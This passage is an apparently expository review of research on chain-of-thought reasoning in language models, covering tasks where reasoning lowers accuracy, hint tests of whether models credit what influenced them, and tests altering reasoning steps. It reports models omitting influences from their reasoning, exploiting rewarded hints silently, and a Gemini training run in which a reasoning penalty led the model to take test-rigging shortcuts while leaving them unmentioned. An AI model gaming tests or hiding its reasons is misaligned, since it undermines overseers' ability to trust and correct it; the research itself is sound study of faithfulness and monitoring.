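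Describing a remembered face is also a separate task from recognising it, so these results provide little evidence about talking while one works. Studies of insight problems, whose solutions tend to arrive suddenly, are more relevant, but researchers disagree about whether talking interferes with solving them. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that some findings of no effect were wrong.

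### Six tasks on which verbal thought harms people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this kind of research to predict where written reasoning would make models perform worse. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. They expected models to do worse too if the cause was language itself or a tendency to look for simple rules, but not if it was a human limitation such as a small working memory.

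| Task | Effect of chain of thought on models | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising words from an artificial grammar | Less accurate in seven of eight models | The pattern is hard to state |
| Recognising a face | Less accurate in all six models | Words do not distinguish the faces |
| Learning labels with exceptions | 129 to 331 per cent more passes in all three models | Reasoning favours a simple rule |
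| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Mixed, with some very large gains | Models have seen a great deal of formal logic |
| Judging when tilted glasses will spill | No significant difference | Models lack the motor experience that helps people |
| Choosing the best of four flats | Mostly more accurate | All the information stays in the model's input |

An artificial grammar can be drawn as points joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from start to finish spells a word. A simple grammar might produce TXS, TXXS and TXXXS, but not TXTS. People who have seen enough examples can often recognise new words without being able to state the rule. In each of the 4,400 problems, the model was given 15 words from one grammar and had to judge whether another word belonged with them. The words that did not belong differed by one letter from a word the grammar could produce.

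With chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 64.4 per cent and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 70.7 to 62.7 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose slightly, from 65.9 to 67.7 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

The largest gap in the study, 36.3 points, comes from a weaker comparison between two different models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 per cent on 440 of the problems. Liu and colleagues could not switch off its reasoning, so they compared it with GPT-4o, which scored 94.0 per cent when it answered directly. The models also differ in training, so the gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning. However, GPT-4o alone showed a drop almost as large in a further test, from the same 94.0 per cent baseline to 62.5 per cent with chain of thought.

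For the face task, Liu and colleagues generated 500 problems. In each, the model was given one face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all matched on seven features, including age group, eye colour and hair. With reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 51.2 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8 to 94.8. All six models got worse, but for one the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44). That model and one other scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing even without reasoning. The explanation can't be quite the same as for eyewitnesses. The models still had the first picture in their input, so describing it could not have damaged their memory of it.

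The task with exceptions shows most clearly how reasoning can go wrong. A model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o learned a list in 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly, but it needed 12.5 with chain of thought and often never finished. Its accuracy with chain of thought stuck at about eight out of ten, the score for following the one-feature rule and ignoring the exceptions.

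When Liu and colleagues explicitly told the models to match licence plates, the harm disappeared. The problem was therefore the poor method the models tended to use when they wrote out their reasoning without that instruction, not writing itself. This is what one would expect if writing selects a line of reasoning.

On the three remaining tasks, the results varied by model. With one set of sentences, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting inconsistencies from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2 to 68.2. People in the original study had no training in logic, which may be why explaining an inconsistency misled them. On the task about flats, Claude 3 Opus rose from 35 to 50 per cent when the options were close. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with chain of thought, mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge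 another possibility, that adapting the tasks for models removed whatever makes them hard for people.

The researchers also tested whether they could have found these failures by chance. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of direct and step-by-step answers, and no sample had as large an average drop in performance as their own 50 results. Those results come from only six kinds of task, so they are less independent than the calculation assumes. Still, the psychological literature seems to be a good guide to where written reasoning might fail.

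### Learning from examples and following instructions

The models in that study date from 2024. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in 16 models of about the same age, on a wider range of problems. In each problem, the model saw a few inputs with their outputs and had to give the output for a new input. The nine datasets included grid puzzles, number lists and translation into invented languages. Direct answers beat chain of thought by 5.1 percentage points on average.

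In their filler condition, the models recited between one and eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, or counted down from a number between 50 and 400, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer, which suggests that any text between the examples and the answer lowers accuracy. On two datasets, though, the models did better after filler than after their own reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so the content of the reasoning must have caused some of the loss in accuracy.

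To find out what was wrong with the content, Zheng and colleagues tested separately whether models could state the rule behind the examples and whether they could apply the correct rule. Stating the rule was harder. On one set of invented-language problems, models managed both steps only 5.3 per cent of the time but answered 16.7 per cent correctly with chain of thought. They must often have reached the right answer without relying on stating the right rule.

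Reasoning models did better, but not clearly better than direct answers. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 per cent, against 26.5 for direct answers from its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. As with the instructions above, the average hides both gains and losses. R1 scored 6.5 points higher on visual puzzles and 6.8 points lower on translating sentences into a logical notation. It also used about 13 times as many tokens.

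Asking for reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that nearly all the models they tested scored lower with reasoning on the prompts that Senthil Kumar later used. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent. Reasoning sometimes led a model to add a helpful comment after the phrase that was supposed to end the response, or to put English into an answer meant to be entirely in another language.

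The losses are much smaller in models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6 per cent without its thinking mode and 90.2 with it, and R1 scored 83.3 against V3's 85.2. Li and colleagues note that the paired models may differ in other ways. Senthil Kumar avoided that problem by using the same parameters in both modes. The Qwen3 models lost 0.6 to 3.5 points, but three of the four Hunyuan models gained up to 3.3 points.

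Results with newer models are also mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle individual characters, found that thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks that the model could nearly always do without it. None of these studies repeats the grammar, face or vehicle tasks, so it is unclear whether thinking would hurt current reasoning models as much on them.

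Relying less on patterns absorbed from examples sometimes helps. Tests of implicit social bias measure associations that people or models have picked up without stating them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar results and finds that reasoning weakens some of these biases.

### How thinking changes the reading of "some" and "or"

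When someone says "Some boys play", listeners usually conclude that not all of them do. Logically, the sentence is still true if every boy plays, but a speaker who knew that would probably have said "all". Linguists call such an inference an implicature. Similarly, people usually take "or" to mean "one or the other but not both". Either reading can be reasonable, so these sentences can reveal a change in how a model interprets language that is not simply a gain or loss of ability.

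Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied how much a model thought while keeping its parameters fixed. They asked it, for instance, whether the speaker of "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Answering "yes" follows the everyday reading, which includes this implicature, and "no" follows the literal one. According to one theory, implicatures take effort, so more thinking should produce more of them. According to another, they arise by default and people cancel them after checking the literal meaning.

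Thinking made most models more literal. With thinking, Qwen3-32B used the everyday reading of "some" 51 percentage points less often and that of "or" 47 points less often. For GPT-5, the rates fell by 21 and 19 points between its lowest and highest settings. Of 40 open models, 30 became reliably more literal on at least one of the two words. Four moved the other way, five showed no significant change, and one changed only when the options were yes and no.

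Inferences that depend on context generally held up or improved with thinking. Someone who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of such indirect answers by 17.5 points. The model also handled figurative language better, so thinking did not make it more literal about everything.

Kou and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at various points and made it answer, to see where the reading changed. For Qwen3-8B and "some", the results rose and then collapsed.

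| Reasoning before the forced answer | Share of everyday readings |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| First 128 tokens | 52.0% |
| All of it | 1.1% |

Asking a model to think aloud briefly could therefore have the opposite effect from asking it to think aloud at length. The early rise did not occur in Qwen3-32B, which showed only the fall. A forced answer shows what the model would say if it stopped reasoning at that point, which may differ from any interpretation it had settled on.

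The exceptions include recent and capable models. Thinking strengthened the everyday reading of "some" by 9 and 17 points in the two versions of DeepSeek-V4. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 21 points towards that reading when the options were yes and no, but 5 points away from it when it was asked whether the inference follows from the sentence and had three options. Testing that model with only one of these question formats would have been misleading.

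Training can also change how a model answers without thinking. In the OLMo-3 family, the everyday reading of "some" fell from 76 per cent in the original model to 40 per cent after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, even when the model answered without thinking. At a later stage of training, thinking lowered it by 32 points, but by only 3 at the end of reinforcement learning, because answers given without thinking had become more literal too. A small difference between answers with and without thinking may therefore mean that training has already shifted both.

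### Choosing between gambles

Risky choices also allow more than one reasonable answer, since someone may prefer a certain $50 to a 70 per cent chance of $100. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave such choices to 20 models and 360 people. They asked the models for a choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a mathematical explanation. They compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the highest average payoff.

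The models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models, which developers have not trained for mathematical reasoning. Among leading models, the choices of reasoning models correlated with the agent's at 0.86 or higher, while the correlation for conversational models was below 0.5. For people, it was 0.14. Conversational models were also more affected by the order of the options and by whether the wording described gains or losses.

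Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most conversational models behave more like the payoff-maximising agent. Asking for mathematics often reversed part of this shift, perhaps because the models wrote more without calculating better. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded much as the conversational models did, and two open reasoning models changed only when asked for mathematics.

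Reasoning models are probably stable because they usually reason before they respond. They still write out their reasoning when asked for no explanation, so a sentence of explanation adds little. The experiment does not show that their choices are independent of this written reasoning. Comparing pairs of open models suggests that training matters a great deal. For example, the conversational version of Qwen2.5-7B was in one group and the mathematical version was in the other.

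Ge and colleagues built all the choices from only three basic pairs of gambles. They also did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it, so some of the effect may come from the instruction alone. A move towards the highest average payoff is not necessarily an improvement, because a person who cannot afford to lose may sensibly prefer the safer option.

### Where written reasoning clearly helps

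The gains on mathematics are far larger than most of these losses. In tests described earlier, written reasoning doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition problems and nearly tripled Qwen3-8B's on AIME. A large review by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems and can lower accuracy on tasks such as classifying text.

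Symbolic tasks vary widely, and chain of thought doesn't help with all of them. Llama-3-8B was much better at predicting a program's output when prompted for steps, but in Zheng and colleagues' tests, chain of thought did more harm on symbolic grid puzzles than on text problems. A program contains its own rules, so the model only has to follow them and can use its text to keep track of the results. In the grid puzzles, the model has to infer the rule from a few examples, and if it writes down a wrong one, every later step can build on the mistake.

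## Whether models report what influenced them

A model may misreport the reasons for its answer even when thinking aloud doesn't change the answer. Psychologists can rarely check such reports in people, but language model researchers can introduce a known influence on an answer. In a hint test, they add a clue to a question, see whether the model's answer follows it, and check whether the model reports this influence in its written reasoning.

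### The hint test on one question

*Inference-Time-Compute* (Chua and Evans, 2025) illustrates the test with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The question is which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The options include (A) Mississippian and (B) Hohokam.

1. The model reasons in writing about the plain question and picks A, which is correct.
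2. The experimenter adds "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B" and runs the model again.
3. If the model now picks B, the answer counts as switched. Any other result drops out of the test.
4. A second model, acting as judge, reads the reasoning and decides whether it credits the hint.

In one response that passes, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit, but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another that fails, the model wrote that the Hohokam were associated with the temple mounds and answered B without mentioning the professor.

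The score is a simple share:

acknowledgement rate = A / S

Here S is the number of answers that switched to the hinted option, and A is the number of those whose reasoning cites the hint as a reason. Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 questions, each with a hint towards an option the model did not originally choose. If 40 answers switch and the reasoning for 24 of them cites the hint as a reason, the rate is 24/40, or 60 per cent.

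Some of those 40 answers might have switched anyway, because models sometimes change their answers when the prompt changes in a trivial way. To estimate how many, the researcher can replace the hint with an irrelevant sentence and count the answers that still switch to the hinted option. If 8 do, the hint caused only about 32 of the switches. If the model never mentioned the hint after a chance switch, the corrected rate is 24/32, or 75 per cent. If it always did, only 16 of the 24 acknowledgements followed switches that the hint caused, and the rate is 16/32, or 50 per cent. The researcher can't tell which switches were due to chance, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two.

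This problem is smaller when a hint changes many answers. If 2 of 60 switches were due to chance, a measured rate of 60 per cent would correspond to a true rate of between 59 and 62 per cent. Chua and Evans found that models switched answers about 1 to 5 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to the hint. Their hints typically made reasoning models switch 10 to 30 per cent of the time, so chance could considerably affect the measured rate for the weakest hints.

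### Reasoning models acknowledge more

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Barez and colleagues describe one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

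Developers had not trained those models to reason at length. Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven others. When the professor's opinion changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the opinion's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how much R1's rate depended on the kind of hint.

| Hint | DeepSeek-R1 | Best of the seven non-reasoning models |
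|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 2% |
| A black square beside one option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 25% | 3% |
| The same question, wrongly answered, among the examples | 25% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% |

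A model that writes at length might mention every hint, including those that had no effect. So Chua and Evans also counted how often models credited a hint when their answer had not switched. After adjusting for this, the reasoning models still did better on most hints. But on the last two hints in the table, they did no better than a model that acknowledged hints at random.

R1 and V3 were built on the same base model, so the gap between them probably comes from later training. After further training on R1's reasoning, Llama-70B went from almost never acknowledging the professor to doing so 48 per cent of the time. Chua and Evans also told the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, but this did not significantly improve their rates of acknowledgement. Asking a model to think aloud more fully evidently doesn't ensure that it will mention what changed its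 answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six types of hint in 2025 and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The models' reasoning traces also tended to be longer when they left the hint out, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

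### Twelve models and two ways of judging them

Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, most of them newer than R1. The models answered 300 MMLU questions and 198 graduate-level science questions, first without a hint and then with each of six types of hint. One type, which only reordered the options, changed few answers, and Young left it out of the main count. With the other five, the models switched answers 10,276 times.

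The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

Young also judged the same answers with a more lenient procedure. A program first searched the reasoning for words connected with the hint, such as "professor", and passed any trace that contained them. Three other models judged the rest by majority vote. The overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent, and the ranking of the hints changed.

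| What the hint said | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| This is the answer key, in a block of data about the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

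Of all the hints, the professor's was the second least likely to be acknowledged when Sonnet was the judge, but the most likely under the keyword procedure. Models evidently mentioned the professor in nearly all of the traces, often without crediting the professor for the answer. If a model writes "The professor says B, but let me work it out" and then reasons to B, the reader knows that it noticed the hint, but not that it would have answered A otherwise. A strict judge would fail this response, as would Chua and Evans's judge, which looked for a statement that the hint had changed the model's choice.

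The strict standard is better for finding out whether a model reports its reasons. The lenient one may be enough for someone who only needs a warning that a hint was present. The absolute rates are hard to interpret without the judge's instructions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent with Sonnet and 94.8 per cent with the keyword procedure, while Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39 per cent. Young attributes the difference from that study to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

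Differences between hints are more informative when the same judge scores them all. With Sonnet as the judge, models acknowledged hints most often when the hint involved gaming a grader or using stolen answers, and least often when it involved agreeing with an expert or with the model's own past answer. Chua and Evans suggest that training may make some influences more acceptable to mention than others. An unusual phrase such as "unauthorized access" may also prompt a model to comment on it. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

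Searching by keyword alone, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its traces and none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it may also arise because final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns a hint. Either way, people who read only the answer will miss most of these acknowledgements.

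### What a missing acknowledgement means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses leaving something out with getting it wrong. Written reasoning must compress a great deal of computation into a few sentences, so it is always incomplete. In the terms Russo and colleagues used for people, failing to mention the hint is an error of omission, and the rest of the reasoning may contain no errors of commission.

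Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to look for evidence for the Hohokam, and that evidence leads it to answer B. The reasons it writes down are real steps towards the answer, although the text leaves out why the model looked for them. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints could work partly through the written reasoning, even when the text never mentioned the hints. Many of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests, which check whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

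Barez and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a model has to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and the prompt contains the false statement "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model might copy the 32 into its last line as though it had added the numbers itself. Its text would then misdescribe where the answer came from, as well as omitting the hint. The usual hint test would score this response the same as one that only omitted a hint.

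Barez and colleagues require written reasoning to include the important causes of an answer, but not every computation. A hint that passes the switching test is normally an important cause, because the model gave a different answer without it. How much leaving out the hint matters depends on what a reader wants to know. The reader can check a claim about the Hohokam whether or not the text mentions the professor, but without that mention they can't predict that the model would have answered A if the professor had said A.

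Another objection is that the hints are easy to use. A model can copy an option from its prompt in one pass through its layers, without writing anything down. Its failure to mention such a hint is therefore weak evidence that it could hide an influence that takes many steps to work out. If the model had to do a long calculation to get the hinted option from the prompt, it would probably have to write out the calculation, and a reader would see it.

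This limits what can be concluded from a low score, but many influences outside the laboratory are just as easy for a model to use, such as a user's stated opinion or the order of a list. Hint tests are a reasonable guide to whether models mention influences of this kind, but they provide little evidence about whether models could carry out a long plan without writing about it.

### Sampling the reasoning more than once

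A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it may credit a hint in one response and leave it out of the next. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k responses acknowledges the hint. For each question they generate 128 responses and keep the n whose answers switched to the hinted option. If c of these acknowledge the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

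where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the probability that none of the k chosen responses acknowledges the hint. The final score is the average over all questions with enough switched answers.

Their main experiments used three models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, none trained as a reasoning model. They report that their findings extend to larger models and to reasoning models. In single responses from the three small models, at least 80 per cent of the switched answers failed the hint test. With 16 responses, Google's Gemma 3 4B acknowledged the professor at least once in close to 90 per cent of cases. The rate rose more slowly for the two Llama models and stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint was a black square or a tag in a block of data, extra samples made little difference for any of the three.

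Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, meaning that the model can credit the professor but often doesn't. They add that the measure would be uninformative if it rose equally for every hint.

However, their measure can make rare acknowledgements look common. If 40 responses to a question switched and only 4 of them credit the hint, faithful@1 is 10 per cent but faithful@16 is 88 per cent. The flat results for the other hints may mean that the models almost never mention them. Faithful@k shows whether a model will ever acknowledge an influence, which is useful to a researcher who can draw many samples. For someone who reads a single response, faithful@1 is more useful.

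### How training changes what models mention

Reinforcement learning can change how often a model mentions an influence without weakening the influence. The effect depends partly on which parts of the response are graded. Chua and Evans collected pairs of responses in which a reasoning model gave the same answer to the same question but credited the hint in only one. They had GPT-4o rate how well each response followed the user's instructions. GPT-4o rated the response that left out the hint higher in 63 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the reasoning model. Training with such a grader would teach a model to stop mentioning hints, even if nobody intended it. A grader that checked only the final answer would score both responses equally.

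Reinforcement learning that checks only the answer does not guarantee openness either. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, such training taught models to exploit hints that earned reward, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning gives it a direct incentive to leave things out. Suppose a coding task gives 1 point when a program passes its tests. An honest solution passes 60 per cent of the time, while a shortcut that rigs the result always passes. If the developer deducts half a point whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut, the model scores 0.6 on average with honest solutions, 0.5 with a shortcut it mentions, and 1 with a shortcut it leaves out of its reasoning.

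Something like this happened by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

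If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start, it took about 126 by the end, and the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. Judging by the vocabulary of its reasoning, cheating would have seemed to fall by more than half.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to other training. But in a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the model's silence about them in the penalised run. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

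Developers could also reward models for mentioning hints. Zaman and Srivastava warn that this might improve test scores without making the reasoning reflect what decided the answer. A model could learn to write "I am following the professor" whenever a professor appeared in the prompt. It would then get full marks on switched answers, and only a check of the answers that had not switched would reveal that it used the phrase there too.

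## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. A hint test does not show this, because it only checks whether the model mentions something that influenced its answer.

### Five ways to alter the reasoning

Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 15 rolls, sells 38 and packs the rest in bags of four. To find the number of bags, a model writes three steps: 6 × 15 = 90, 90 − 38 = 52 and 52 ÷ 4 = 13. An experimenter could alter these steps in five ways.

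| Alteration | What the model sees before answering | If it still answers 13 | If its answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | Only "6 × 15 = 90" | It could manage without the later steps | It needed them, or the sudden stop confused it |
| Removing a step | The first and third steps | It did not need the second, or found 52 elsewhere in the text | It needed the second step |
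| Planting an error | "90 − 38 = 56", from which it has to continue | It ignored the error or corrected it | It followed the error, or the error confused it |
| Paraphrasing | "Out of 90 rolls, 52 remain", and so on | The exact wording did not matter | The wording carried information, or the paraphrase changed the meaning |
| Using filler | Rows of dots | It did not need the words | It needed the words, or the dots confused it |

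The planted error is especially useful because the experimenter can predict which answer it will lead to. A model that continues from 56 will divide by 4 and answer 14, so that answer shows that the model used the altered step. An answer of 17 might only show that the alteration disrupted the model's calculation.

An answer of 13 is harder to interpret. The model might write "wait, 90 − 38 is 52", or it might carry on from 52 without comment. Neither response shows that the original text was useless, since people who spot a slip in their notes still rely on the rest. Removing a step raises a similar problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that a model with several routes to an answer will keep that answer when a step disappears, even if it really does reason through those routes.

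### The first tests

Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it and tested filler in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Most of their experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table below covers four of those sets, and its last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over different places in the reasoning.

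| Questions | Effect of reasoning on accuracy | Answers changed by cutting short | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | +15.3 points | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | +1.0 points | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | −4.7 points | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | +0.8 points | 2% | 7% |

The model relied heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, 96 per cent of which it could answer without reasoning. On the logic questions, the written reasoning affected many answers but barely raised accuracy, presumably because it changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every question set, which is evidence against the idea that this model encoded useful information in its choice of words.

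Smaller models often depended more on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. Lanham and colleagues also tested addition, varying how many numbers the model had to add and how long the numbers were. At any given size, models depended more on their reasoning when the sums were harder. This suggests that models rely on written reasoning when they can't get the answer without it.

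### Easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in written reasoning about questions of varying difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The error might be a changed number, a swapped operator or a confident claim that a wrong option was right. They counted how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

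| Model | GSM8K (school word problems) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma nearly always recovered from an error in a school word problem but often failed to in a difficult puzzle. The main test used different kinds of error for different problem sets, so Jia and Mu also compared the same kind across tasks. A changed number led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 64.5 per cent on hard arithmetic. Adding 1 to the number did about as much damage as doubling it. Early errors carried through to the answer more often than late ones (33.5 against 22.5 per cent), partly because more steps followed them.

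Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation that their statistical model explained to difficulty, and 0.8 per cent to the kind of error. But the kind of error mattered much more on hard arithmetic, where false statements in words carried through to the answer only 18.6 per cent of the time, less than a third as often as changed numbers.

Their automatic labels also exaggerate the gap between easy and hard questions. Two people checked a random sample and found that the error had carried through in 24 per cent of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations, where the automatic labels gave 44 per cent. They found 15 per cent for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order stayed the same. It is much less clear whether a model that recovered had noticed the error. Depending on its instructions, the judging model classed between 4 and 89 per cent of recoveries as ignoring the error.

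The DeepSeek model, a small reasoning model, recovered far more often than the others. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work. But they altered only the steps it wrote after its thinking phase, so it may already have reached an answer.

Difficulty can also come from missing knowledge. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, gave four small open models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. These ranged from English to Yoruba, in which models have far less text to learn from. They measured dependence mainly by how far an alteration lowered the probability of the model's original answer:

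Δ log p = log z − log z′

Here z is the probability of that answer with the original reasoning and z′ its probability with the altered reasoning. If a planted mistake cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is log 2, or about 0.69. A count of changed answers would miss this effect if the model still gave the same answer.

On factual questions, replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite affected 4 per cent of answers in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba. A model that can recall a fact in English can answer without following faulty reasoning about it. On mathematics and logic questions, which a model has to work out in any language, the effect of this kind of mistake showed no such trend across languages.

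Only 35 per cent of the Yoruba responses were usable, compared with 97 per cent in English, so the results for the two languages may come from different mixes of questions. Among questions with usable answers in both languages, the mistake still changed the answer more often in Yoruba. On factual questions, it changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On mathematics and logic questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

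A model may be unable to do some tasks without writing. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) considers such tasks, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) cites it for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. This fits the limits on what a model can do in one pass. But a model that has to write down running totals to finish a long sum does not need every sentence around them, so some of those sentences may be misleading.

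### When the alteration itself disrupts the model

A changed answer is weaker evidence that the answer depended on the written steps if any disruption to the text would have changed it. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. With thinking off, the model chose to speak at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Thinking reduced this to 23.2 per cent, but raised the share of right moments to speak that the model missed from 2.6 to 57.9 per cent.

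Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7 per cent of the decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, the model's default when it answers without reasoning first. Mendi and Bent conclude that disrupting the usual format pushes the model back towards this default, so the raw rate of changed answers overstates how much the content of the reasoning matters. They use the 12.6-point difference between the two tests to estimate the effect of the content, since keeping half the real reasoning preserved that many more decisions.

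The neutral text removed the content as well as disrupting the format, so the missing content may account for some of the 40.3 per cent. The difference is therefore good evidence that the content matters, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model to depend on its reasoning. The model earned a bonus for a correct decision if cutting the reasoning short would have changed that decision. After three training runs, the difference between the two alterations was 6.3, 8.0 and 11.0 points, no better than before training. A model could earn the bonus by depending on whether a block of reasoning was present, regardless of what it contained.

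*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents by following five set steps. Cutting the reasoning after the second step lowered accuracy from 78.1 to 32.6 per cent. That is below the 44.7 per cent average for answering without the documents, so losing the last three steps can hardly explain the whole drop. The cut probably stopped the model partway through a required format, before it could reach the marker for its final answer.

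Paraphrasing can also change the meaning unintentionally. In Resck and colleagues' experiments, paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as planted mistakes did. The researchers concluded that their paraphrases had altered the content, and treated them as another way of corrupting the reasoning. An experimenter who assumed that the meaning had stayed the same might have taken the result as evidence of a hidden code.

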